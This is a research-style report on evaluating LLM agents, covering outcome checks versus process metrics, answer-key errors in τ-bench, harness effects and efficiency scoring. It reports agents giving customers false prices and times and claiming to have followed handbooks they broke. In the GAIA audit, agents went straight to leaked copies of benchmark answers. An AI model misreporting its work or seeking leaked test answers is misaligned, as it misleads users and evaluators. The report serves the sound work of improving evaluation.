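# Measuring how LLM agents use tools, how reliable they are and how well their plans hold up, and what expert and model grading cost

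## Why a success rate is not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when it pursues a task over several steps and can call tools, which are outside programs that look something up or change something. Agents handle customer requests, repair software, search the web and fill in forms. Their makers and buyers mostly judge them by a success rate, which is the share of test tasks on which the agent reached the correct end result. This rate is easy to understand and usually easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how the agent reached the result or whether it would do so again.

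In this report, a tool call is one request from the agent to a tool, such as a search, a database query or a mouse click. A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the full record (messages, tool calls, their results and the final answer). The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and limits and records what it does.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 article from the company behind the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness can affect results a good deal. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran five models on the same 570 tasks, each under two harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 4.4 percentage points more tasks under its own family's harness than under a generic one, while GLM-5.2 passed 6.8 points fewer. A model's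 success rate is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

Three kinds of grader can turn a trajectory into a score: code, human experts and LLM judges. Code can compare the database after the run with the expected one, or count the calls. It is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it rejects valid solutions that its author did not foresee. Anthropic treats the grades of human experts who read the trajectory as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive to get. An LLM judge is a language model given written criteria. It can grade free text and open-ended tasks at a fraction of the cost of an expert, but its verdicts can vary from one reading to the next, and somebody has to check them against expert grades.

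Each of these graders can assess the end of a run or the whole run. An outcome check tests only the final answer or the final state. If an agent's last message is "Your flight has been booked", the outcome check tests whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of the message. A process metric is a number computed from the trajectory.

### One refund, three runs

Suppose a customer of an online shop finds two charges of $49.99 and asks for the second one back. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm that the charge is a duplicate and still eligible for a refund before it pays.

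In the first run, the agent opens the account, reads both charges, checks eligibility and issues the refund. In the second, it does the same but also makes a dozen other lookups, including old orders, the shipping policy and the same account page again. In the third, it opens the account, reads the charges and issues the refund without checking eligibility, though the charge happens to be eligible.

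All three runs end with the same $49.99 refund for the same charge, so an outcome check passes all three and the success rate is 100%. Counting tool calls would not help much either, because the third run has the fewest and would rank best.

Agents with the same success rate can differ in efficiency, reliability and planning robustness. Efficiency is how much of an agent's tool use was necessary. Extra lookups add expense and delay. Reliability is how consistently the agent performs on repeated runs, which matters if it is to work unattended. The chance of succeeding on every run falls faster than people expect as the number of runs grows. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Planning robustness is how well the agent can still reach its goal when a tool fails, an interface changes, a user rewords the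 instruction or a step proves impossible. This matters for any agent used where conditions change. If the eligibility service goes down, a robust agent tries another source or tells the customer there will be a delay.

The third run has a worse defect than wasted calls. It succeeded only because the customer was eligible for a refund, which the agent never checked. If 95 out of 100 such customers are eligible, an agent that never checks scores 95% and wrongly pays refunds to the other five. Another agent might check every time but fail to complete five refunds because of a timeout. It also scores 95%, but the shop only has to send five emails to apologize.

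### How often a success hides a broken procedure

Nothing in the software stops the third run. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) traces the problem to common test environments in which some tools that change the database accept any well-formed call, including calls that the written policy forbids. The policy is only a document that the model is instructed to follow, so when an agent skips a check, no tool returns an error and the transcript looks normal.

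The most detailed count of such successes comes from Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. The three researchers, who work at the travel-technology company Amadeus, used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. They took its airline and retail tasks and ran three models as agents (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3), four times per task. GPT-5 then served as the judge. It received the policy, the reference information for the task and the full transcript, and it applied six tests to each run:

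- whether the agent's actions kept to the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were true
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether the data it gave the customer matched what its tools had returned
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A run still counted as a success only if it passed the benchmark's own check and all six tests. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the benchmark's check failed at least one of the six tests.

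| Agent and domain | Success rate | Success with all six tests passed | All four runs succeed | All four succeed and pass all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
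| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The range is wide mostly because the models differ. GPT-5 lost about 27% of its successes in both domains, while Mistral lost 76% in one and 78% in the other. In retail, a buyer looking only at success rate would see Mistral seven points ahead of Kimi, but Mistral is eleven points behind when the score also accounts for procedure.

Some of the hidden violations were serious. In one Mistral run, a customer asked for a better cabin. The agent said the original fare was $131, although its tool had returned $161. It said the upgrade would cost $69 more, and the customer agreed. It then charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The run counted as a success because the cabin, passenger and bags matched the expected database. In a Kimi run, the agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that the 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

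These numbers cover much more than skipped checks. In the airline runs, missing checks and forbidden actions or decisions together made up between 24% and 35% of the violations, depending on the model. The rest were mostly false statements about the policy or the data. A run must also pass all six tests to count as a success, so a run that misquotes one baggage rule fails just like one that makes an unauthorized charge.

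The judge seems to have raised few false alarms. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 124. But this check can't show how many violations the judge missed, and LLM judges do miss skipped steps, so the true share may be higher. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the agents, which makes its lead over the other two less certain.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) more directly measures the narrower failure in the refund example, where an agent acts without first doing the required lookup. Among runs that passed the outcome check, it measures the share of state-changing calls that lacked a required earlier lookup. For a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, the share was 25.4% in the airline tasks and 47.6% in retail. The paper's own tool for keeping agents to the policy reduced these shares to 15.6% and 34.7%.

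Newer models have not made the habit disappear. Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in which code verifies that an agent established the necessary facts before it acted. They tested five models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under two harnesses each. Some of the tasks call for exactly one consequential action. In the runs where the agent attempted that action, it did so before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and harness. (This counts premature actions whether or not the end state came out right, so it measures the skipping and not how much of it a success rate would hide.)

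When the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness carried out the action successfully at least 93% of the time. So the agents mostly know how to issue a refund, but they are bad at finding out first whether they should. Ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation for this. When GLM-5.2, under its own family's harness, only had to say whether an action should go ahead, it gave the right verdict on 97.7% of fixed cases. When it had to investigate and act, it passed 32.1% of the single-action tasks.

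One experiment from the same work closely resembles the third refund run. Lin and colleagues took 43 of the single-action tasks and made one decisive record unavailable, so that no agent could establish what it needed. Each of the three agents tested still went ahead in about half of its runs.

An evaluator can't reliably tell whether a run succeeded from the agent's closing message alone. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long company handbooks, found that in nearly every failed run the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the section it had broken.

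A success rate also hides wasted and invalid tool calls. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two GPT-5.4 agents on 200 function-calling tasks. One followed an unchecked plan, and the other followed a plan that a second model had verified before execution. Both succeeded on 94% of the tasks, but the agent with the unchecked plan avoided invalid tool calls in only 47% of its runs, compared with 94% for the agent with the verified plan. With a weaker model, Llama-4 Maverick, 138 of the unchecked planner's 148 successes came after at least one invalid call. This difference would matter to an operator whose tools charge money or send emails. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents while their set of tools changes, found a similar problem in how agents select tools. An agent built on GPT-5.5 found 90% of the tools relevant to its tasks, but about four in five of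 the tools it retrieved were irrelevant.

A success rate can still give some indication of safety. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) returned to a set of 690 office tasks on which the best agent of March 2024, GPT-4, had completed 43%. Claude Fable 5 now completes 98%, and unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, have fallen from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. On those tasks, the models that complete the most also do the least harm. The success rate is less useful for detecting luck, because WorkBench classifies runs only as correct, failed but harmless, or harmful, and a run that skipped a check but still got the right result counts as correct. It also barely distinguishes between the best agents once they reach 98%.

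### Grading results or grading paths

Many engineers who build evaluations still prefer not to grade the steps an agent takes, because different sequences can work equally well. Suppose the agent must look up the charges, the eligibility and the payment method before it issues the refund. It can do these lookups in six different orders, all equally good. A test that compares the run with one reference sequence fails the other five, and it also fails any agent that finds two of the facts on the same page.

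Anthropic found tests of this kind too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. The article says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks.

Both Google and Anthropic object to requiring a fixed sequence of steps, but neither rejects process metrics altogether. Google proposes instead an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem successfully and safely, which requires reading the steps. Anthropic's article sketches a refund example to show the full range of graders. The example requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, caps the refund at $100 and allows at most ten turns.

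Outcome checks can also mark good alternative solutions as failures. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had in mind, but it failed the evaluation as written. τ²-bench scores the final state of the database and the agent's final communication, not the steps the agent took.

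Cao and colleagues describe a similar case. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the policy did not allow it. The agent refused, then offered to book a new flight, which the policy permits. The benchmark would have failed the agent for making that booking, because it treated any change to the database as an error. The run passed only because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to book the flight. In both cases the test author had imagined too few good solutions. This problem can arise at the end of a run as easily as in the middle.

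The way out is to score conditions instead of sequences. Lin and colleagues attach to each consequential action *a* a set of requirements *R(a)*, the facts that the agent must have established before acting:

*a* is supported if and only if every *r* in *R(a)* is established before *a*.

Each fact is tied to the record it came from, so reading $49.99 from the first charge does not establish the amount of the second, even though the figures match. For the refund, all six orders pass. The run with a dozen extra lookups also passes, although it is wasteful. The run that skipped the eligibility check fails. When a task needs several actions, the agent may take them in any order that respects their dependencies. For example, it must issue the refund before it sends a notice that quotes the refund number. Code does all of this scoring without an LLM judge. Evidence graphs extend the idea to efficiency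 by checking whether each call brought the agent closer to a fact it needed.

Rezaeian and colleagues impose a weaker condition. The environment must be able to execute each call in its current state, and any executable route gets full credit. This condition is easier to apply to an existing benchmark because it needs no list of required facts. But if the refund tool accepts any well-formed call, the run without the eligibility check passes.

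The objection therefore rules out sequence matching but not condition checking. It still applies in part to condition checking, because somebody has to write the conditions, and a bad list produces alarming numbers about trivial violations. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, used a language model to extract rules from agents' instructions and then check trajectories against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 broke at least one rule. That 83% looks worse than anything in the table above, but across all of that model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Another 11 were sums the agent did without the calculator tool its instructions required, such as correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507.

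The same method also detected seven cases in which a different model, o4-mini, changed accounts without authenticating the customer. A single percentage of runs with a violation counts both kinds of lapse the same way. Sharma and colleagues want instructions to separate what an agent must do from what it should do, and they warn that overlapping rules can penalize one mistake twice. Until someone sorts the rules this way, a violation rate is nearly impossible to interpret, and readers should ask to see the most common violations before believing it.

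Some work has no written procedure to check against. Most of what a good analyst does before signing off a market study is tacit, and Cao and colleagues concede that their method does not cover violations of such unwritten norms. An expert reading the trajectory may notice them.

A process metric can also give a bad run a perfect score. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, GPT-5.5 was handling an employee's departure and should have stopped and escalated. It had retrieved every fact it needed to see that, but in every trial examined it went ahead, revoking access and announcing the departure to colleagues. A metric that only counted the evidence gathered would have missed this error, so an outcome check is still necessary.

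For some tasks, the steps an agent takes hardly matter. If it repairs a program in a sealed copy of the code and a thorough set of tests passes, the order in which it opened the files affects little besides the cost of the run. Grading the result is then enough, along with a count of calls or tokens. A refund is different because the agent acts on the real account as it goes, so the money has already been sent by the time anyone checks the final state.

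## Preparing the tasks and checking the success score

Measurements of efficiency, reliability and planning robustness all depend on the outcome check, because evaluators usually measure efficiency only on successful runs and the other two by counting successes. All three measurements will be wrong if the check marks correct runs as failures, if some tasks are impossible, or if a tool crashes for reasons unrelated to the agent. These faults are common, and they are easiest to find before the main runs begin.

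### Tasks, harness and logs

The first step is to choose tasks with outcomes that can be checked. In τ-bench, the outcome is the final state of the database. In GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web, read files and run code, each question has a short factual answer that the agent's answer must match. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a check test exactly what the task statement asks for. Otherwise, an agent can pass while ignoring a stated condition, or fail despite doing everything the task asked.

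Tasks where the agent should refuse need extra care, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build and test outcome checks, examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 24 of them the reference solution changes nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes the check just as a correct run does. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a bad run that passed for this reason. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making the returns. The expected database was also unchanged, so the run counted as a success. An evaluator can find such tasks by running a do-nothing agent on the whole set, and then add a second success condition to the tasks that agent passes.

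The next step is to fix the harness, which includes the versions of the software and tools and the limits on time, steps and tokens. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed five minutes for a τ-bench task and ten for a GAIA task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that if most failures come from runs that hit a limit, a slightly faster agent can look much more capable. The log should therefore record why each run ended.

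The log should also contain the whole trajectory, everything the agent received before it started, and the grader's input, criteria and verdict. Collecting the agent's starting instructions is harder than it sounds, because they come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider. For agents that work through a screen, the log should also include screenshots. Dong and colleagues had two LLM judges look for correct runs among those recorded as failures. Without the screenshots, one judge found 8 such runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

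### Replaying a reference solution

A reference solution is a known correct way to do the task, usually supplied with the benchmark. The evaluator runs it through the harness to confirm that it passes the task's check. *Veritas* did this for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment did not build. Half of the tasks were therefore unusable on that set-up. The cause may be the set-up rather than the benchmark, but an agent running there would fail those tasks either way.

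The opposite test is to submit something that should fail. On 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, *Veritas* tried an empty patch and, where it could build one, a deliberately corrupted patch. These failed on every repeat for 138 tasks. Results for the other two changed between repeats, so the study excluded them. Reliability measurements have to exclude such tasks, because an inconsistent check makes a consistent agent look erratic.

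### Errors in τ-bench's answer key

Replaying the reference solution does not catch errors in the solution itself, because the check was built around it, so somebody has to read the tasks. A team at Amazon did this for τ-bench in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and, by Rabanser and colleagues' count, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

In one of them, a customer had a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent issue a compensation certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer wanted neither, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In a retail task, the answer key required exchanging a product for the identical product, which the policy forbids.

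Other tasks were too vague to grade fairly. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two and the check accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found that the instructions had too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They add that τ²-bench inherited the problems in both domains.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same airline tasks and learned of the Amazon audit only afterwards. They found 25 faulty tasks. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas two auditors who each flagged half of the tasks at random would agree on about 25. The finding that about half of the tasks are faulty is therefore solid, but exactly which tasks are faulty remains uncertain.

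Kirgis and colleagues used a method that other evaluators can copy. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two language models then read the logs of failed runs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. The models caught 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but about a third of one model's flags and a quarter of the other's were false alarms. Models can therefore help evaluators decide which tasks to read first, but people still need to check the tasks themselves. Because the method starts from failures, it tends to miss errors that let bad runs pass.

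### How the scores moved

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the faulty tasks, clarified the vague ones and ran three models on both versions, three times each:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. Some of the rise probably comes from the clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer. But a buyer choosing a model by the original scores would have rejected GPT-5.

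Rabanser and colleagues took the simpler course of dropping the 24 faulty tasks and keeping the other 26. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* leaderboard for all 50 tasks, 13 agents have a mean success rate of 44.4%, and the best scores 58.8%. On the leaderboard for the 26 clean tasks, 13 agents have a mean of 62.0%, and the best scores 83.1%. The two leaderboards may not list the same 13 agents. The effect is larger on stricter measures, such as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five of its runs. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the tasks they had found faulty, the average of this share over 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

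A wrong answer key also makes an agent look overconfident. To measure confidence calibration, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each run how sure it is that it succeeded, and compare its answers with the results of the outcome check. Suppose an agent says it is 80% sure on each of 50 tasks and solves 40 of them, so its confidence matches its success rate. If the key is wrong on 10 of those 40 tasks, the check counts only 30 successes, and the measured success rate falls to 60%.

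More generally, let *p* be the true success rate of a well-calibrated agent and *f* the share of its correct runs that the check rejects. If the check passes no bad runs, then:

measured success = *p*(1 − *f*), and apparent overconfidence = *p* × *f*.

In the example, *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.25, so the agent looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. It can't correct for this, because it never sees the key.

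The results fit this explanation. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved more than any other reliability measure on the clean tasks. Consistency across runs did not reliably improve, which is also unsurprising, because an agent that fails all five runs because of a wrong answer key already looks perfectly consistent on that task.

### The GAIA harness

A correct answer key is not enough if the agent can read it. The Princeton team found this problem in its own harness for GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the team's results, describes three leaks:

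- **Answers in the input files.** The file with each task's input also held the correct answer. The harness passed only the input to the agent, but the agent had access to the folder. The team removed the answers from the files.
- **The benchmark's name in file paths.** Many tasks come with attachments, and the paths to them included the name of the benchmark. This revealed to the agent that it was taking a common test. The team took the name out.
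- **Copies of the answers online.** The team found many cases in which the agent had gone straight to a known copy. Many GAIA tasks require web browsing, so switching off the connection was not an option. The team blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

Blocking known sites does not stop an agent from finding a new copy, so an evaluator who gives agents web access still has to search the logs for visits to such pages.

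The same audit found faults that lowered scores. A missing import made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The agent could load some Python packages but could not load many of their parts, and it had a function for reading files but none for writing them. The team fixed these faults too.

The leaks could raise the success rate and the missing tools could lower it, so nobody could tell from the rate alone whether it was too high or too low. Even if the errors had cancelled out, the results would have suggested that the agent could not handle spreadsheets, when it had never had a tool to open one.

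### Correct work that the check rejects

Dong and colleagues checked whether 150 runs had been correctly recorded as failures in five benchmarks of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop software through the screen. Two LLM judges read all 150 runs, and two groups of people read 104 of them, including every run on which the judges disagreed. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the check rejected it, and in the other seven the task was broken.

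| Benchmark | What the check examines | Failures audited | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

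The faults follow from what each check examines. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld's checks missed valid solutions that didn't end in the expected state, and one of its tasks was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench sent agents to the live web, where they ran into search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHA pages, which are designed to block programs. WorkArena's check of specific records produced no wrong verdicts in this sample.

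Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If its failures resemble those in the audit, about four of the 40 were actually correct and about two were on impossible tasks, so the corrected rate is 64 out of 98, or 65%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the sample for each benchmark is small and people disagree about what counts as a wrong verdict. On the 104 runs that both human groups and both judges labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% to 20% depending on who did the labelling. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes, so we can't tell from the audit how many were undeserved.

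Vaghasiya and colleagues checked passes as well as failures. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). On τ²-bench they disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts. Eight of these were correct runs marked as failures, and three were bad runs marked as successes. In one false failure, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required "1628" in the reply, a total that included the cancelled flights. Two of the four authors work at CoreThink AI, and the paper promotes its own benchmark, so they had some interest in finding faults elsewhere, but the cases they describe are easy to verify.

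Such an audit need not take long. The experts spent 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per run. At that rate, reviewing one run of each of the 50 airline tasks would take about nine hours.

### Why results may not carry over to another harness

A fixed harness makes runs comparable, but the results apply only to that harness. Lin and colleagues found that switching harnesses can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. One reason is that providers now train their models to work well in their own harnesses, so a model may fail in an open-source harness on tasks it would complete in the provider's product.

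Instructions can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a benchmark with instructions for the agent to abstain in some cases, while the harness encouraged it to return as much information as possible. A harness may also lack software the agent needs. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. The research group Epoch AI found that a better harness improved leading models' results on SWE-bench by as much as 20%.

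Process metrics are probably even more sensitive to the harness than success rates. If one harness returns a customer's whole account in one call and another needs three calls for the same data, the same model looks less efficient in the second. A harness can also hide errors from the agent. Rabanser and colleagues test how agents cope with faults by injecting them into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, however, the software that injects a fault also tries up to three times to recover from it before the agent sees an error. With the probabilities they give, the agent would see errors on only about 2% of calls. It may therefore look robust when the harness handled most of the faults.

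Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and warn that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results. A company that has already chosen its harness should test agents in that one. Someone who wants to compare models in general should use at least two harnesses and report the results for each separately.

### Checklist before the main runs

- Run the reference solution through every task, and repair or drop the tasks it fails.
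- Run a do-nothing agent too, and add a condition to any task it passes.
- Read the tasks that nearly every agent fails, and a sample of the runs that pass.
- Search the agent's files, file paths and web access for answers.
- Test every tool on every type of file the tasks use.
- Record the versions of the benchmark, model, harness and tools, and all limits.
- Log every input, call, result and verdict, and the reason each run ended.
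- Repeat part of the evaluation in a second harness, or in the one that will go into use.

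## Measuring how efficiently an agent uses tools

An agent can waste tool calls by looking up a fact it already has, sending a malformed request, reading the wrong document, or opening ten files one by one when a single call would do. Counts of calls or tokens are easy to collect, but they don't distinguish this waste from useful work. To do that, an evaluator has to work out what the task required, which takes much more effort.

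### Calls, rounds, tokens, time and money

The simplest measure of efficiency is the number of tool calls in a run. An evaluator can also count rounds or tokens. In each round, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply, which may contain one tool call, several or none. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers use them to measure and bill usage. The other common measures are elapsed time and cost in dollars.

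These measures can rank the same agents differently. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, introduced TAE-Bench, a benchmark for the efficiency of tool use. In one of its tasks the agent audits 32 receipts, and four models did this correctly:

| Model | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

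Sol combined the receipts into four sheets, so it needed few calls to read them. Terra made 32 separate text-recognition calls but sent them in two rounds. Sol is therefore the most efficient when measured by calls, and Terra when measured by rounds.

Tokens can reverse the order again. On the benchmark's 148 routine tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged fewer calls than Terra (14.7 against 18.6) but more tokens (331,000 against 224,000). The likely reason is that Astra makes about one call per round, so it needs more rounds, and it has to reread the conversation in each one. If every round adds *a* tokens to the conversation, the total read over *J* rounds is:

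*a* + 2*a* + … + *Ja* = *aJ*(*J* + 1)/2

Doubling the rounds would then nearly quadruple the tokens. In the actual runs, a typical model used about three times as many tokens when it took twice as many rounds. For all 27 models tested, the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls did.

Token counts also don't match price exactly. Providers usually charge less for text that the model rereads from a cache, and on the 158 tasks that Astra and Terra both solved, cached rereading accounted for all of Astra's extra tokens. The price gap is therefore probably smaller than the token gap. Comparisons between companies are rough because providers count tokens differently. Because prices change, an evaluator should record the count for each type of token as well as the dollar total.

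Elapsed time needs to be measured separately from the number of rounds, because calls sent in the same round may still run one after another. It also depends on server load, which slows down an efficient agent as much as a wasteful one.

### Reporting accuracy and cost together

An agent can easily lower its cost by doing the task badly. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed plotting accuracy and cost on the same chart. The best agents form the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if every agent that beats it on one measure is worse on the other. A buyer who chooses an agent off the frontier could have chosen another with the same accuracy for less money or more accuracy for the same money.

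The paper also separates fixed costs, which a developer pays once to tune an agent for a task, from variable costs, which arise on every run. If a developer spends $1,000 shortening an agent's instructions and saves one cent per run, the work pays for itself after 100,000 runs. That makes sense for a busy customer-service agent but not for an agent that writes one report a week.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later applied this approach to nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of them, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Measuring tokens instead of dollars also changed which models were on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the one for accuracy and dollars in only one, because its tokens were expensive.

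Developers now tune harnesses for both quality and cost. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) does this automatically, either by searching for a range of good trade-offs or by minimizing cost at a required level of quality. Most buyers have the second goal. They can set the lowest success rate they would accept and look for the cheapest agent that reaches it, averaging several runs because cost varies between them.

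### The share of calls that succeed first time

A slightly finer measure looks at whether each call worked:

first-time success rate = calls that run successfully at the first attempt / all calls

Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAgent*, used this measure for an agent that searches clinical-trial records and medical papers. The rate was 0.56 with Gemini 3.0 Flash, 0.49 with DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode and 0.39 with the same model in its ordinary mode. They also computed a plan-quality score, which does not penalize a failed call if the agent recovers from it but does penalize calls that fetch information the agent already has. DeepSeek's reasoning mode scored highest, at 0.97, compared with 0.94 for Gemini. The rate would matter more to an operator who pays for each call, and the plan-quality score to one who only needs the agent to eventually complete the task.

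It helps to sort failed calls by cause, because a malformed request and a call to a tool that doesn't exist need different fixes. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports the rate of each error and the overall share of attempted calls that fail.

A call can run without error and still be useless, which is a weakness of all these rates. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that plan outings from maps and social-media posts. Only a small fraction of the failed calls were badly formatted. Most returned little or nothing because the query was too broad, too vague or aimed at the wrong thing.

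Results from TAE-Bench suggest that counting errors can miss most of the difference in efficiency between two models. On the tasks both solved, MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task than the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. About 82% of that difference came from calls that ran properly but found nothing new that the task needed, and only 8% came from errors and exact repeats. Between Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan hy4, which are from different companies, the figures were 84% and 1%.

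### The shortest known path divided by the actual path

Research on robot navigation had faced the same problem earlier. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a score that combines success with the length of the route:

score = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* × *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of test runs, *Sᵢ* is 1 if run *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest possible path, and *pᵢ* is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches every goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest path when it succeeds but fails half the time. The difference matters to most buyers, so reports should also give the success rate and the path ratio separately.

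*LifePlanner* applies the ratio to tools by dividing the number of calls in a reference solution by the number the agent made, capped at 1. The average fell from 76% on single lookups to 45% on the hardest tasks. But this version ignores whether the agent succeeded, so an agent that makes one call and guesses gets a perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved a little like this. It used the fewest tokens of the ten models tested, but it often stopped before it had the evidence it needed, and it passed 14% of the hardest trip-planning tasks, half as many as the best model.

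Requiring success would fix that problem, but tool calls would still lack a common unit. A robot's shortest path can be read from a map and measured in metres, whereas one tool call can do much more work than another. Suppose the reference solution opens ten spreadsheets with ten calls, and an agent writes one script that reads all ten. The ratio of reference calls to agent calls is 10, which the cap reduces to 1. The agent could run nine more useless scripts and still score 1. If the evaluator makes the script the reference instead, an agent that opens each spreadsheet separately scores 0.1, although every call fetched something it needed.

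Comparing the order of calls works even less well, because the script has no call in common with the ten-call solution and would score zero. Such cases are not rare. Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro both answered one TAE-Bench task correctly, but Astra did the encoding, solving and saving in a single Python call, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro spread the same work over eight calls, with some extra checks.

Human performance can serve as the reference too. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, had people do 58 ride-hailing tasks in the agent's place, and took the median number of tool calls and of messages to the customer as the reference for each task. They then showed annotators pairs of successful runs by different models and asked which was more efficient. From these choices they fitted a score:

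score = success × 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

An extra message therefore lowers the score about as much as two extra calls. A run with 18 extra calls and no extra messages scores 0.11, and a run with one extra call and seven extra messages scores 0.16.

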